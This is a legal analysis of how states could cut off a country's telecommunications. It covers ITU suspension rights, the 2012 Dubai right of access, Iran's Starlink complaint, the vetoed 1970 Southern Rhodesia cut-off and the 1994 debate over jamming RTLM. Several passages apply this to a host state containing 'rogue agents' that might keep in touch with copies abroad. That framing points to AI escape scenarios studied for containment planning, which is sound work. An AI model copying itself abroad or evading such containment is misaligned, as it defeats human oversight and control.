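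D has lost its connection to H without having agreed to anything. But the constitution gives D no right to use C's network, and the right to suspend service under Article 35 expressly covers transit. Under the Regulations, operators provide international services by mutual agreement, so D's operators would have to find another partner. If a sixth state, E, is willing to carry the traffic by satellite or through a new land link, A, B and C cannot use ITU law to stop it.

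H has the same rights as every other state, so if some of A's traffic with other countries crosses H's territory, H may suspend that transit in return, again by sending one notice. H may also have claims under other treaties. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for instance, requires A to let H's embassy communicate freely with its government for official purposes, so A would have to leave the embassy some working connection. A trade agreement might also contain promises about telecommunications, usually with exceptions for national security.

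The ITU process would be simpler if H were a breakaway territory outside the organization. Article 51 allows members to set their own conditions for accepting traffic from a non-member state. They would still have to follow the constitution's rules for any traffic they accepted.

### What the ITU cannot do

No ITU body can order a cut-off. The Secretary-General forwards notices of suspension but cannot approve or reject them, and the ITU's governing council cannot require other members to join a suspension. The constitution also has no procedure for disconnecting a member that breaks its rules. The penalty it does provide is loss of the vote, for members whose contributions are two years or more in arrears. In the 1960s and 1970s, ITU conferences excluded South Africa's delegates because of apartheid, but this did not interrupt the country's telephone service.

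The ITU is almost as weak at settling disputes. Article 56 lets members choose negotiation, diplomacy or any other method they agree on. If they adopt none of these, either side may turn to arbitration under a procedure in the ITU Convention, a treaty that accompanies the constitution. Each side appoints an arbitrator within three months, and the two arbitrators choose a third. A government that does not want a ruling can avoid one by not appointing an arbitrator. ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference 2023* (2023) also contains an Optional Protocol that lets the Secretary-General make the missing appointment. But the protocol applies only between states that have joined it, and even then H would be offline for months before a tribunal existed.

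Aviation law helps an isolated country more than ITU law does. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the council of the UN's civil aviation agency, which can decide disputes between members, and in 2020 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the council could hear the case. H could not take A to the ITU's council in the same way. The ITU may ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question within the ITU's field, but the opinion would not bind A.

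If the Security Council ordered a cut-off, the ITU would have some duty to help. Article 49 of its constitution refers to a 1947 agreement with the UN, in which the ITU undertakes to cooperate with the UN and its principal organs and to give them "all possible assistance", in accordance with the Charter and the ITU's own treaty. The Security Council is one of those organs, although the clause does not name it. The International Labour Organization's agreement with the UN is more explicit, since it provides for assistance in carrying out the Council's decisions on peace and security.

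This assistance would probably consist of information and messages. The ITU could tell the Council which satellite systems have registered frequencies for use over H, or quickly circulate the order to telecommunications ministries. It could not shut down a cable, because it does not operate any. The agreement also requires the ITU to take account of its members outside the UN, and the Charter does not bind these states in the same way. Under Article 103 of the Charter, the Council's order would override UN members' conflicting ITU duties even without the agreement.

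### The Dubai conference and the "right of access"

The most serious attempt to limit suspension came in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai to revise the 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations. US sanctions had led American companies to refuse some online services to users in Cuba, Iran and Sudan. Those countries, with support from many African and Arab states as well as China and Russia, wanted the treaty to protect governments against this kind of exclusion. They proposed that the preamble recognize "the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services".

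ITU conferences normally decide by consensus. On 13 December, after long argument, Iran called for a vote, and the line passed by 77 votes to 33 with 8 abstentions. The United States announced it would not sign the treaty, and Canada and the United Kingdom also refused. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so. Those that did not included Australia, Japan, India and every member of the European Union. Besides the right of access, many of these governments objected to new provisions on security and unwanted bulk messages, which they feared would encourage government control of the internet. On access, some argued that human rights belong to people, whereas the line gave a new right to states.

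The vote therefore left two versions of the Regulations in force. A revision binds only states that accept it, but under Article 54 a state that signed and then stayed silent counts as having accepted after thirty-six months. The 2012 version took effect on 1 January 2015, so that period ended at the start of 2018. States that neither signed nor later joined remain under the 1988 version, which has no right of access. If the United States suspended service with H, H could not invoke the right of access adopted in Dubai against it.

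The line would be of little use to H even against a state that accepted the 2012 version, because it is in the preamble, which can help lawyers interpret a treaty but does not normally create obligations. The same preamble fully recognizes each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications, and Article 9 of the Regulations is written on the assumption that states may suspend service "partially or totally". If the line did conflict with the right to suspend, that right would prevail, because Article 4 of the ITU constitution places the constitution above the Regulations.

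ITU members have since argued about the line without settling what it means. According to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on the International Telecommunication Regulations (EG-ITRs)* (2022), some members of the group considered it useful and compatible with state sovereignty. Others thought it created a legal ambiguity, because it stated a right but not what states or companies had to do about it. Some also found it difficult to apply to internet-based services. The group could not agree on what to do with the Regulations. Some members wanted to negotiate a single updated version, while others considered the whole treaty obsolete and saw no practical harm in having two texts.

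In *Overall considerations and detailed analysis*, a paper for a later expert group, Hill (2024) argued that the line has no operative effect because it is in the preamble, and invited governments to consider repealing it. This argument deserves attention because the paper otherwise defends the 2012 Regulations against much of the criticism they have received. Hill's follow-up paper, *Items for the Final Report Annex* (2024), sets the 1988 and 2012 versions side by side and leaves blank the space for a 1988 equivalent of the line. These papers give one participant's opinion and do not bind the group, but Hill's conclusion follows fairly directly from the text. A host state could cite the right of access in speeches and perhaps in negotiations, but it would be unwise to build a legal case on it.

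Hill also claimed that nearly all international internet traffic depends on a clause in the Regulations that lets operators make special arrangements with one another. By contrast, some governments in the earlier group said that the Regulations were no longer used in their regions. If they are right, the Regulations matter less, but states would still have the right to suspend telecommunications because it comes from the ITU Constitution.

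### Iran's complaint about Starlink

The ITU regulates radio in more detail than cables, and Iran has invoked the radio rules against Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Under the Radio Regulations, nobody may operate a transmitter without a licence from the government responsible for the territory. Starlink terminals transmit to satellites, and Iran says people have smuggled them into the country and used them without its permission. According to an ITU document, Iran's complaint was on the agenda for the Radio Regulations Board's first meeting of 2023. The Board consists of individuals elected by governments to apply these rules.

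Iran's complaint concerned the United States and Norway, which share responsibility for Starlink's registration with the ITU. Their regulators replied that SpaceX had not authorized Starlink's use in Iran and that Iran's own government might be the user (de Selding, *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*). In October 2023 the Board still asked both countries to take "immediate action to disable" the terminals in Iran (de Selding, *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*).

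The American regulator then argued that Iran was free to control its borders and enforce its laws, "but this is not a matter for the ITU". Kratos' *US FCC to regulators LEO constellations can't deny coverage by geography* quotes this argument. According to the same article, the Board held in June 2024 that the regulator had avoided the question, and that a state must make any satellite operator it authorizes stop unlawful transmissions.

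In November 2024 the Board expressed "grave concern at the complete lack of progress" (ITU, 2024). But it also narrowed its request, saying that the operator and the responsible governments did not have to track terminals that other countries had licensed or exclude a whole territory from the satellite system. At another meeting, the ITU reports, Iran said it had no equipment that could find every unauthorized terminal in the country. The Board noted with concern that Norway had not replied. The United States objected that the Board was exceeding its mandate under the ITU constitution.

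In November 2025 the United States stated that it had met all its obligations, according to *Countering Misinformation* (2026), an article by the digital rights group ASL19. Iran made a further filing in June 2026, *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (ITU, 2026), and was still asking the Board for help more than three years after its first complaint.

The Board's reasoning would favour a host state that wanted to isolate itself. If H closed its own gateways to contain rogue agents, it could insist that foreign governments make their satellite operators stop serving unlicensed terminals on its territory. Cutting off those terminals could be valuable because the agents might need only a few to keep in touch with copies abroad. Iran's experience suggests that H could not count on the ITU to enforce the demand. A host state that sheltered the agents could avoid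 the licensing problem by licensing the terminals itself. Other states would then have to rely on the government that regulates the satellite operator, which could choose to suspend service with H under Article 35.

### Did the 2026 Doha conference change the rules?

The Doha conference does not appear to have changed the rights to stop and suspend traffic. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the priorities that governments agreed there, including more resilient submarine cables, AI standards, cheaper internet access and disaster communications. The list does not mention stoppage, suspension or a right of access. The priority on resilience supports keeping countries connected, but it creates no duty to serve any particular country.

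Two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed amending Resolution 146, which governs how the ITU reviews the Regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* (2026). Other proposals were to reopen treaty negotiations or end the reviews. The outcome is not yet public because the ITU has restricted the provisional final documents to authorized users, according to CircleID.

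The Doha conference could not have revised the Regulations, whatever those documents contain about Resolution 146, because only a separate world conference on international telecommunications can do that. It had the power to amend the constitution with the support of two-thirds of the delegations entitled to vote. But under Article 55 an amendment enters into force only between states that have ratified it, on a date that the conference sets. A government that suspended service with a host state in December 2026 would therefore still be acting under the existing Article 35.

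## Southern Rhodesia: the cut-off vetoed in 1970

On 17 March 1970, nine of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to sever Southern Rhodesia's remaining external links, including its post, telephones and radio, but Britain and the United States vetoed the proposal. This is probably the closest the Council has come to using the communications clause of Article 41 against a whole country. Speakers in the debate raised objections that anyone proposing a later cut-off would have to answer.

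### Independence and the first sanctions

Southern Rhodesia had governed itself since 1923 but was still a British colony. About 200,000 whites ruled more than four million black people there, and Britain refused to grant independence without progress towards majority rule. On 11 November 1965 Southern Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence anyway. The Council condemned the declaration the next day and called on states not to recognize Smith's government.

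Southern Rhodesia was still legally British territory, so Britain could have consented to almost any measure against the colony. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could also veto any measure it disliked.

The Council began with voluntary measures. Then, in resolution 232 of December 1966, it determined that the situation threatened international peace and for the first time ordered all UN members to apply economic sanctions. They had to stop buying the colony's main exports, such as tobacco, sugar and chrome, and stop supplying it with arms and oil. In resolution 253 of May 1968, the Council widened the ban to almost all trade, prohibited investment, stopped airlines from serving the colony and created a committee to monitor compliance.

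Resolution 253 exempted medical supplies, school equipment, publications, news material and, in special humanitarian circumstances, food. So in 1968 the Council was already using Article 41 to stop nearly everything, but it chose to let information through.

### Draft S/9696 and its sixth paragraph

Algeria, Nepal, Pakistan, Senegal and Zambia made the first proposal to cut communications in June 1969. Their draft Security Council resolution would have required UN members to sever all relations with the regime immediately, including "postal, telephonic and wireless communications and other means of communication". It also called for the use of force to end the rebellion. Seven Council members, including the United States, declined to support the draft, leaving it one vote short of the nine it needed.

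Smith's government declared a republic on 2 March 1970. Britain asked for an urgent meeting of the Security Council, but its draft resolution did little more than condemn the regime and require states not to recognize or assist it. On 11 March Burundi, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Syria and Zambia submitted a much stronger draft, S/9696. Its fifth paragraph condemned Britain's refusal to use force, and its eighth condemned Portugal and South Africa for helping the regime. The sixth would have cut the colony's remaining links, and the ninth would have extended the sanctions to Portugal and South Africa.

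The records of the debate describe paragraph 6 but do not quote it. In the UN Security Council's *1533rd Meeting* (1970), Pakistan's representative said that S/9696 contained the main elements of the 1969 draft. Pakistan wanted states to sever railway, sea and air transport links and postal, telephone and wireless communications. The Hindu reported after the vote that the draft would have severed "postal, radio and telecommunications connections".

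These accounts broadly agree on the scope of the paragraph. A lawyer who wanted to copy it would still need its exact wording, because an exception for emergency calls or family letters would make the measure much milder. The American representative complained that the paragraph would bar US citizens in the colony from all contact with the outside world, which suggests that it contained no such exception.

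### How the draft reached nine votes

According to the official record of the UN Security Council's 17 March meeting, *Fifteen Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1970), the draft got the nine votes it needed only because its sponsors gave up two paragraphs during the meeting.

Lord Caradon, the British representative, asked the Council to postpone the vote for 24 hours so that members could consider a compromise Finland was preparing. The sponsors refused, saying that everyone had known the two drafts for days. Charles Yost, the American representative, then asked for half an hour because he had learned that the sponsors might drop some paragraphs to win over undecided members, and he said US instructions did not cover that. The Council rejected both requests by the same margin.

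Spain asked for separate votes on paragraphs 8 and 9, and the sponsors agreed. Each paragraph received seven votes and failed. Spain and China (then represented by the government in Taiwan) abstained on both paragraphs but voted for the rest of the draft, bringing its total to nine votes. Colombia, Finland, France and Nicaragua abstained in that vote.

| Text or motion | For | Against | Abstaining |
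|---|---|---|---|
| British motion to adjourn until the next day | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| American motion to suspend for half an hour | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| British draft | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| S/9696, paragraph 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| S/9696, paragraph 9 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| S/9696 without paragraphs 8 and 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Resolution 277, the next day | 14 | 0 | 1 |

With only seven or eight votes, the draft would have failed even without a veto. Caradon complained afterwards that the sponsors had made a bargain to force a British veto. Burundi's representative, Terence, answered that they had invited Britain to propose improvements to their text. The next day, Zambia's minister said with some pride that the African and Asian members had outwitted the two big powers at their own game.

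The veto was the first the United States had cast. By Yost's count, the Soviet Union had cast more than a hundred.

No member asked for a separate vote on paragraph 6, so the Council never voted on the communications cut-off alone. Some of the nine supporters had mixed feelings about the rest of the text. China, for example, had said that it would abstain on the condemnation of Britain if the Council voted on that paragraph separately. The double veto also does not prove that paragraph 6 would have failed by itself. Yost said that the United States could not support it, but a permanent member can withhold support by abstaining, without vetoing. The United States took a similar course a day later over a transport ban it disliked.

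### The American objections

Yost gave two main reasons for the veto. The first was that the draft condemned Britain for not using force, and so implicitly called on it to use force. The United States thought an invasion dangerous and unlikely to help. Caradon had already told the Council that Britain had kept no army in the colony since it became self-governing, and that using force would therefore mean starting a war in the middle of a continent.

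The second reason was paragraph 6's effect on Americans in the colony. The United States was closing its consulate in Salisbury, the capital, that day, and had assumed that Americans there could still contact their own country and US consulates elsewhere in Africa. Paragraph 6 would have ended this contact and, because it also covered transport, removed their means of leaving. Yost added that many of these Americans were there only to relieve suffering among the black majority.

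This was a serious objection to the draft, but better wording could have met much of it. The Council could have given foreigners time to leave, or kept a supervised telephone service for relief workers and relatives. Neither the United States nor Britain proposed such exceptions on 17 March, and the sponsors did not offer them.

Yost also appealed to American practice, telling the Council on 13 March that the United States tried to keep communications open even with countries it was fighting. On 17 March he cited its postal service with North Korea and with North Vietnam, with which the United States was then at war. The example shows how strongly the United States preferred open channels, but it is little evidence of what the Council may order. Neither vetoing government argued on 17 March that Article 41 did not permit the measure.

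The United States also doubted that the cut-off would work. Yost predicted on 13 March that it would harden the white minority's attitude, and on 17 March that it would have no decisive effect on the regime. He went further on 18 March, according to the UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Thirty-Fifth Meeting* (1970), suggesting that Smith's government might welcome foreign help in "bringing down an iron curtain around its people".

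A government that wants to control what its people hear may not mind losing its foreign telephone lines. On 17 March, Saudi Arabia's representative, Baroody, had proposed almost the opposite of a cut-off. He wanted the UN to broadcast to the colony and to parachute in about 20,000 transistor radios a year. The two ideas could have been partly combined, because states can close telephone and telegraph circuits while their radio stations keep broadcasting across the border. However, it is unclear whether "wireless communications" in the draft included broadcasts.

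These doubts about effectiveness all rest on the assumption that the cut-off was meant to make Smith's government give in. They would be weaker objections to a cut-off meant only to contain rogue agents, but the objection about foreigners trapped without contact would apply just as strongly.

### Burundi and the lesser evil

Caradon's own speeches on 17 March dealt mostly with force and South Africa and barely touched on communications. Britain's objection to the cut-off is known from Terence, who described the private negotiations after the vote. According to the UN Security Council record, he said Britain had wanted to avoid a complete interruption on humanitarian grounds, because the colony had missionaries and other citizens who were not to blame.

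Terence said that the sponsors accepted the humanitarian concern in principle and agreed that nobody could demand the sacrifice of human beings, but that they considered a cut-off the lesser of two evils. He argued that it would impose hardship on innocent people, white and black, but would also help bring about a settlement that benefited everybody in the country. He asked whether the interests of five million people should give way to those of a handful of settlers.

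The argument is partly reasonable, since all broad sanctions hurt innocent people and the Council had already accepted this when it stopped most of the colony's trade. But it also depends on the cut-off bringing a settlement closer, and Terence offered no evidence that it would. Nicol of Sierra Leone, speaking for the sponsors, told the same meeting that leakage through South Africa and the Portuguese territories had made it hopeless to expect sanctions to bring down the regime.

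The sponsors had meant to deal with the leakage through paragraph 9, which applied the sanctions to South Africa and Portugal, but that paragraph was no longer in the draft when the Council voted on the whole text. Without it, South Africa could have undermined the cut-off and faced no penalty under the resolution that the two governments vetoed. This made the hardship harder to justify, even on Burundi's own reasoning.

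### What resolution 277 kept and left out

Finland had been looking for a text that all members could accept. On 13 March its representative, Jakobson, had proposed that the Council use Article 41 to sever diplomatic and other relations and to interrupt transport. His proposal did not include post or telecommunications. After further talks on the morning of 18 March, the Council adopted a revised version as resolution 277. Fourteen members voted for it, and Spain abstained because it thought the text played down Britain's responsibility.

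In paragraph 9 of the resolution, the UN Security Council (1970) ordered member states to immediately sever all "diplomatic, consular, trade, military and other relations" with the regime and to end any representation in the territory. In the same paragraph, it required them to interrupt any existing means of transportation to and from Southern Rhodesia. The Council also demanded the withdrawal of South African police and armed personnel.

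Paragraph 8 kept all the provisions of the earlier resolutions in force, and Jakobson confirmed that these included the humanitarian exceptions from 1968. Britain and the United States both relied on this when they explained their votes.

The UN Security Council record shows that the United States and Britain also had doubts about the transport ban. Yost thought it would cause practical problems for Americans in the colony and harm Zambia's economy, and said the United States would have abstained if the Council had voted on it separately. Caradon, speaking for Britain, took the new ban to cover only road and rail, since resolution 253 already dealt with air transport in detail.

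Resolution 277 did not order states to interrupt post, telephone, telegraph or radio. It also left out the condemnation of Britain for refusing to use force and did not extend the sanctions to South Africa and Portugal.

The words "other relations" in resolution 277 are a weak basis for finding a telecommunications ban, even though a telephone service depends on an arrangement between the operators at each end. Article 41 lists the severance of diplomatic relations and the interruption of communications as separate measures, and the Council had failed to adopt an express communications ban only a day earlier. The United States voted for the resolution at a meeting where it repeated its opposition to cutting communications, so it is unlikely to have thought the text required this.

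The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council* (1970) summarizes Britain's remarks as concerning "the ban on communications" in resolution 277. The phrase could mislead a reader, because the report then explains that it meant road and rail transport. Article 41 itself uses "means of communication" in this broad, older sense, which includes railways and ships as well as telegraphs. Anyone looking for past uses of the clause therefore has to check what each resolution interrupted.

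France later denied, in a letter of 31 March, that Article 41 allows the Council to forbid states to recognize a disputed entity as a state. Its objection did not extend to the communications clause.

In resolutions 253 and 277, the Council had used nearly all the measures listed in Article 41. It had interrupted trade, air traffic and surface transport, and had ordered the end of diplomatic relations. The main measures left were cutting post, telegraph and radio. Their omission was unlikely to be an oversight, because two drafts in nine months had included exactly those measures and the Council could not agree on them.

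### The leak through South Africa and Portuguese territory

Southern Rhodesia had no coast, but it could use ports in South Africa, to the south, and Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony, to the east. The sanctions committee reported in June 1969 that South Africa and Portugal had done nothing to apply resolution 253 and were letting Rhodesian goods pass freely through their territories. As UN members, both were bound by the resolution under Article 25, but neither faced any consequences for ignoring it.

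According to the UN Security Council report, Southern Rhodesia's exports fell to 58% of their 1965 level in 1968. They recovered to about 70% in 1969, even though the Council had made the sanctions almost complete the year before. Imports in 1969 were $278 million. For the first half of that year, investigators could trace only $25 million of imports through international trade statistics, and the rest came from or through neighbouring countries.

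The sanctions had some effect, since exports were still well below their earlier level. But the committee concluded that the measures had not produced the desired results. It was investigating tobacco that traders exported as Malawian with forged certificates of origin, and thirty-one states had not answered the Secretary-General's questions about what they were doing to comply.

A communications cut-off would probably have leaked in the same way. South Africa had no reason to close its telephone lines to a government it supported, and a caller in London could have reached Salisbury through an exchange in Johannesburg. Port officials can inspect a suspicious cargo of tobacco, but a British operator would have had more trouble telling a relayed call from an ordinary call to South Africa. To avoid that problem, it would have had to stop serving South Africa as well.

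The Western powers refused to take that step. Caradon said that Britain, which lived by foreign trade, would commit "economic suicide" if it stopped trading with every country whose policies it opposed. The Soviet representative, Malik, cited a UN study that put British investments in South Africa at over $3.3 billion in 1966. He said such investments assisted South Africa's racists, who were in turn helping Southern Rhodesia. The figure also helps explain why Britain thought extending the sanctions would cost too much. Yost added that sanctions on South Africa and Portugal could hardly work without a comprehensive blockade, which few governments were ready to support.

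Governments that supported the sanctions did not always apply them fully. Botswana, a landlocked neighbour that depended on transport links with the colony, told the UN in 1970 that it could not fully carry out resolution 277. The United States had described its compliance as second to none, but in 1971 Congress openly broke the sanctions by passing the Byrd Amendment, which allowed American companies to import Rhodesian chrome. Congress reversed the measure in 1977.

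### Later proposals and the record since

Some members kept asking for the measures that resolution 277 had omitted. In 1970 Nepal and the Soviet Union asked the sanctions committee to recommend applying Article 41 in full to Southern Rhodesia and extending the sanctions to South Africa and Portugal. According to the UN Security Council report, the committee did not agree and put their proposals in an appendix.

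The committee returned to the question of wider sanctions in 1975. By then Portugal's empire was collapsing and Mozambique had become independent, which was likely to close one of the largest gaps in the existing sanctions. Tanzania would have preferred to apply all the measures in Article 41, including a communications cut-off, but the committee could agree only on much narrower measures. In resolution 388, of April 1976, the Council required states to prevent the insurance of Rhodesian trade and to stop their companies from licensing trade names to businesses in the colony.

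The Council ended the sanctions in December 1979, after the parties agreed on a settlement, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe in 1980. In fourteen years the Council never ordered states to interrupt Southern Rhodesia's post or telecommunications.

The Security Council does not appear to have ordered a general telecommunications cut-off against any other country either. The flight ban on Libya interrupted communications only in the broad sense that includes transport, and the Council did not act on the proposal to disconnect the Angolan rebel movement UNITA. The Council may have taken a minor measure against a particular transmitter or a group's telephones, which would be easy to miss among decades of resolutions. An order to disconnect a whole country would be much harder to miss, because every government would have had to instruct its operators to carry it out.

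The Council does not lose a Charter power by leaving it unused, and nothing in Article 41 makes the communications clause depend on past practice. The lack of practice mainly makes the first order harder to write. A government drafting one in an emergency could copy the trade exceptions of 1968 and the transport ban of 1970, but it would have no tested wording for which calls to let through, how to treat traffic relayed by a neighbour, or when to restore the service.

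## Rwanda, Yugoslavia and Russia: disconnection debated without a Council order

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, NATO's war with Yugoslavia in 1999 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people pressed for part of a country's communications to be cut or feared that it would be. Individual governments, companies and private organizations, rather than the Security Council, decided the question, each under the law that applied to it. Comparing the cases requires knowing who asked for what, on what legal basis, who decided and what was done.

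### Rwanda: the request to jam RTLM

On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Within hours, soldiers and militias from the country's Hutu majority began killing members of the Tutsi minority and Hutu who opposed the killing. They murdered about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days. Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a nominally private station with links to extremists in the government, helped direct the killers. *Countering Hate Messages That Lead to Violence* (Dale 2001) recounts that the station read out the names of "enemies", whom militias then hunted down, and urged listeners to guard roadblocks. In one case it gave the registration number of a red van, and men at a roadblock stopped it and killed everyone inside.

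Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the small UN force in Rwanda, pleaded with UN headquarters to neutralize the station. In Washington, Prudence Bushnell of the State Department's Africa bureau recommended the same. According to The Atlantic Monthly (2001), a US military liaison officer named Tony Marley suggested destroying the antenna, broadcasting messages against the killing, or jamming the signal. All three options were much narrower than a cut-off, since they would have left Rwanda's telephones and other radio stations working.

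Senator Edward Kennedy took up the request on 1 June in his *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (Kennedy, 1994). He asked the US government to arrange the jamming with its allies in the UN and to lend UN forces the necessary equipment. He also offered some evidence that jamming would save lives. On one day in mid-May, RTLM had appealed for an end to the killing, apparently because a senior UN official was about to visit, and human rights organizations noted a marked drop in civilian deaths. The killings resumed when the station went back to inciting them. One day is weak evidence, especially as the militias may have had their own reasons to hold back during the visit, but it suggests that many of them took instructions from the radio.

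The Pentagon had already rejected jamming. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, raised it with the defence secretary at the end of April, and on 5 May Frank Wisner, the department's third-ranking official, replied that it would be "ineffective and expensive". Ferroggiaro (2001) notes in *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* that Wisner thought it wiser to help with relief. The only suitable equipment was the Commando Solo aircraft, which cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and could operate only in a fairly safe area.

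A memo of 9 June, included in the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994), added that the aircraft would have to jam the station 24 hours a day until the massacres ended. At $8,500 an hour, jamming would have cost $204,000 a day, or about $20 million for 100 days. That sum mattered to the officials handling Rwanda, because the department had only about $8 million left for transporting humanitarian aid that July, though it was tiny for a government that spent more than $250 billion a year on defence.

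### The legal objections

Lawyers at the State Department and the Pentagon objected that the United States would violate international agreements on radio transmission if it jammed RTLM on its own. The State Department's lawyers also cited the American commitment to free speech. In the 9 June memo, the Department of Defense added that jamming through the UN would probably require a mandate under Chapter VII, "which is not the case currently".

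The objection based on radio agreements was reasonable, because deliberately jamming a station is a clear case of harmful interference. The Rwandan authorities supported RTLM, so the United States could not rely on their consent to jamming. The free speech objection was much weaker, because the Genocide Convention of 1948 requires its parties to criminalize direct and public incitement to genocide. A UN tribunal later convicted two of RTLM's leaders of that crime.

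The lack of a mandate was a real obstacle, but the Council could have provided one quite easily. On 17 May, three weeks before the memo, it had determined in resolution 918 that the situation in Rwanda was a threat to the peace, which is the finding Article 39 requires, and had imposed an arms embargo under Chapter VII. Another paragraph could have authorized member states to jam RTLM. The government behind the genocide held an elected seat on the Council that year, but it had no veto.

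There is no sign that anyone proposed such a paragraph. Dale found no evidence that the question of jamming came before the UN, but probably meant the Security Council, since Dallaire had raised the station with UN headquarters. American lawyers had identified a lawful route, and the United States, as a permanent member of the Council, was well placed to try it. The memo instead lists the lack of a mandate, the cost and the danger to the aircraft as reasons for doing nothing.

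In late June, the Council authorized France to lead a humanitarian operation in Rwanda and to use all necessary means. According to Dale, the French did not consider jamming because their mandate did not mention it. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997) records in a footnote that a French presidential adviser later said France was willing to stop the broadcasts but could not find the transmitter. Human Rights Watch rejected this explanation. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that the law prevented France from acting, because a mandate to use all necessary means for humanitarian ends could well have covered silencing a station that was directing murders.

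*Killing the Microphone* (Pauli, 2010) reports Metzl's view that international law was a small but significant reason for American inaction. That seems about right. Wisner later recalled that moving the aircraft and getting permission to fly over neighbouring countries would have taken weeks. He also recalled that the underlying problem needed a military solution, and The Atlantic Monthly concludes that nobody senior wanted one. Officials who were already reluctant had little reason to look for a way around their lawyers' doubts.

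### Metzl's case for jamming

Jamie Metzl, a former UN human rights officer, argued after the Rwandan genocide that the American view of jamming was a product of the Cold War. The Soviet Union began jamming American and British broadcasts in 1948 and had about a thousand jamming stations by 1949. The United States responded by defending the free flow of information in nearly absolute terms, since any exception might have helped Moscow justify its jamming. By 1994 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Metzl thought the law should take account of genocide too.

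Metzl also relied on rules against incitement. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites violence. Metzl accepted that an exception for such speech might create a loophole that governments could misuse elsewhere, but he thought preventing genocide was worth that risk.

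Under these rules, RTLM's broadcasts had no claim to legal protection as speech, but that does not quite establish that the United States could jam them. A treaty that requires Rwanda to prohibit incitement does not necessarily allow another state to enforce the prohibition on Rwandan territory. Arguments from the general duty to prevent genocide have the same weakness. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that states must do what they reasonably can to prevent genocide, even abroad, but may act only within the limits of international law. The duty gives a state strong reasons to use its existing powers and to ask the Council for more.

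Pauli offers another basis, the ITU constitution's rule that telecommunications concerning safety of life have absolute priority. That rule determines which messages must go first. It would help a station broadcasting warnings to Tutsi families, but it is hard to read as permission to silence a different station.

The argument is much stronger if the Council gives the order. Dale argued that the Council could order jamming under Article 41 because jamming involves no armed force. Dale also suggested a test, adapted from American constitutional law, that would let the Council act only against speech directed to producing imminent violence and likely to produce it. Pauli preferred seven factors drawn from research on communication, such as whether listeners had other sources of news and whether preparations for killing had begun. RTLM's broadcasts would easily have justified jamming under either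 test, so such a test would mainly be useful in less obvious cases.

Metzl also wanted the UN to have a standing unit to monitor dangerous broadcasts, jam them in extreme cases, and transmit peaceful ones. Price (2000) describes this in *Information Intervention* as a way to give the UN options between a large armed intervention and symbolic gestures. A Los Angeles Times column, *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal*, called it a "jam squad" and a lousy idea. The director of Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, feared that China would ask the unit to jam his station. The worry was fair because Metzl had not defined which messages the unit could block. The UN never set up the unit.

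Consent avoided the legal problem in two later episodes that decade. In July 1995 American officials learned that Hutu extremists were broadcasting against Tutsi from somewhere near the border between Burundi and Zaire. Pentagon staff suggested that, if local forces could not find and destroy the transmitter, the United States should help Burundi's government obtain jamming equipment and train people to use it, according to the Department of Defense. A government that jams an illegal station on its own territory is enforcing its own law. But if the transmitter was in Zaire, Burundi would have had much the same difficulty as the United States had in Rwanda.

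In Bosnia, NATO-led troops controlled important Bosnian Serb television transmitters from October 1997 to April 1998. Price reports that they acted on the orders of the international High Representative, who supervised the peace agreement, with the stated aim of bringing broadcasts into line with it. Physical seizure is far more intrusive than jamming, but it had a firmer legal basis here because the parties to the war had accepted the agreement and the Council had authorized the troops to enforce its military terms. How far those powers extended to the media was still open to argument.

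### Yugoslavia: open internet links and a closed satellite channel

On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, in response to Yugoslavia's campaign against the Albanian population of Kosovo. The Council had imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia a year earlier but did not authorize the bombing, which Russia and China opposed. Neither the embargo nor any other Council decision dealt with the country's communications.

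The threat to Yugoslavia's internet links was largely accidental. On 30 April President Clinton signed an order banning most exports of goods and services to Yugoslavia. Loral Orion, an American satellite company, connected some Yugoslav internet providers to the rest of the world, and it seemed that the sanctions might force it to stop. The providers warned their users, and the news spread quickly.

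No American official appears to have asked for the disconnection. In mid-May the State Department said the government did not intend to cut the links. Its spokesman, James Rubin, argued that open access to the internet could only help Serbs learn what their government was doing in Kosovo. The company kept providing service. The United States had made a similar argument about Southern Rhodesia in 1970, but this time it was at war with the country, and its aircraft were bombing the electricity grid.

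Under international law, the United States could probably have either cut the connection or kept it. Loral Orion was an American company, Article 35 of the ITU constitution allowed a suspension, and no Council decision required one. The outcome depended on a political judgement about who would gain from the connection, and on the wording of the American sanctions, which exempted some communications.

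NATO took a very different view of Serbian state television, RTS, and bombed its Belgrade headquarters on 23 April, killing sixteen people. RTS was back on the air within hours. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that an attack aimed only at propaganda would have been legally doubtful, but it accepted that the building was also part of a military communications network and recommended no investigation. NATO claimed a legal basis in the law of war, which allows a broadcaster's equipment to be targeted if it makes an effective contribution to military action.

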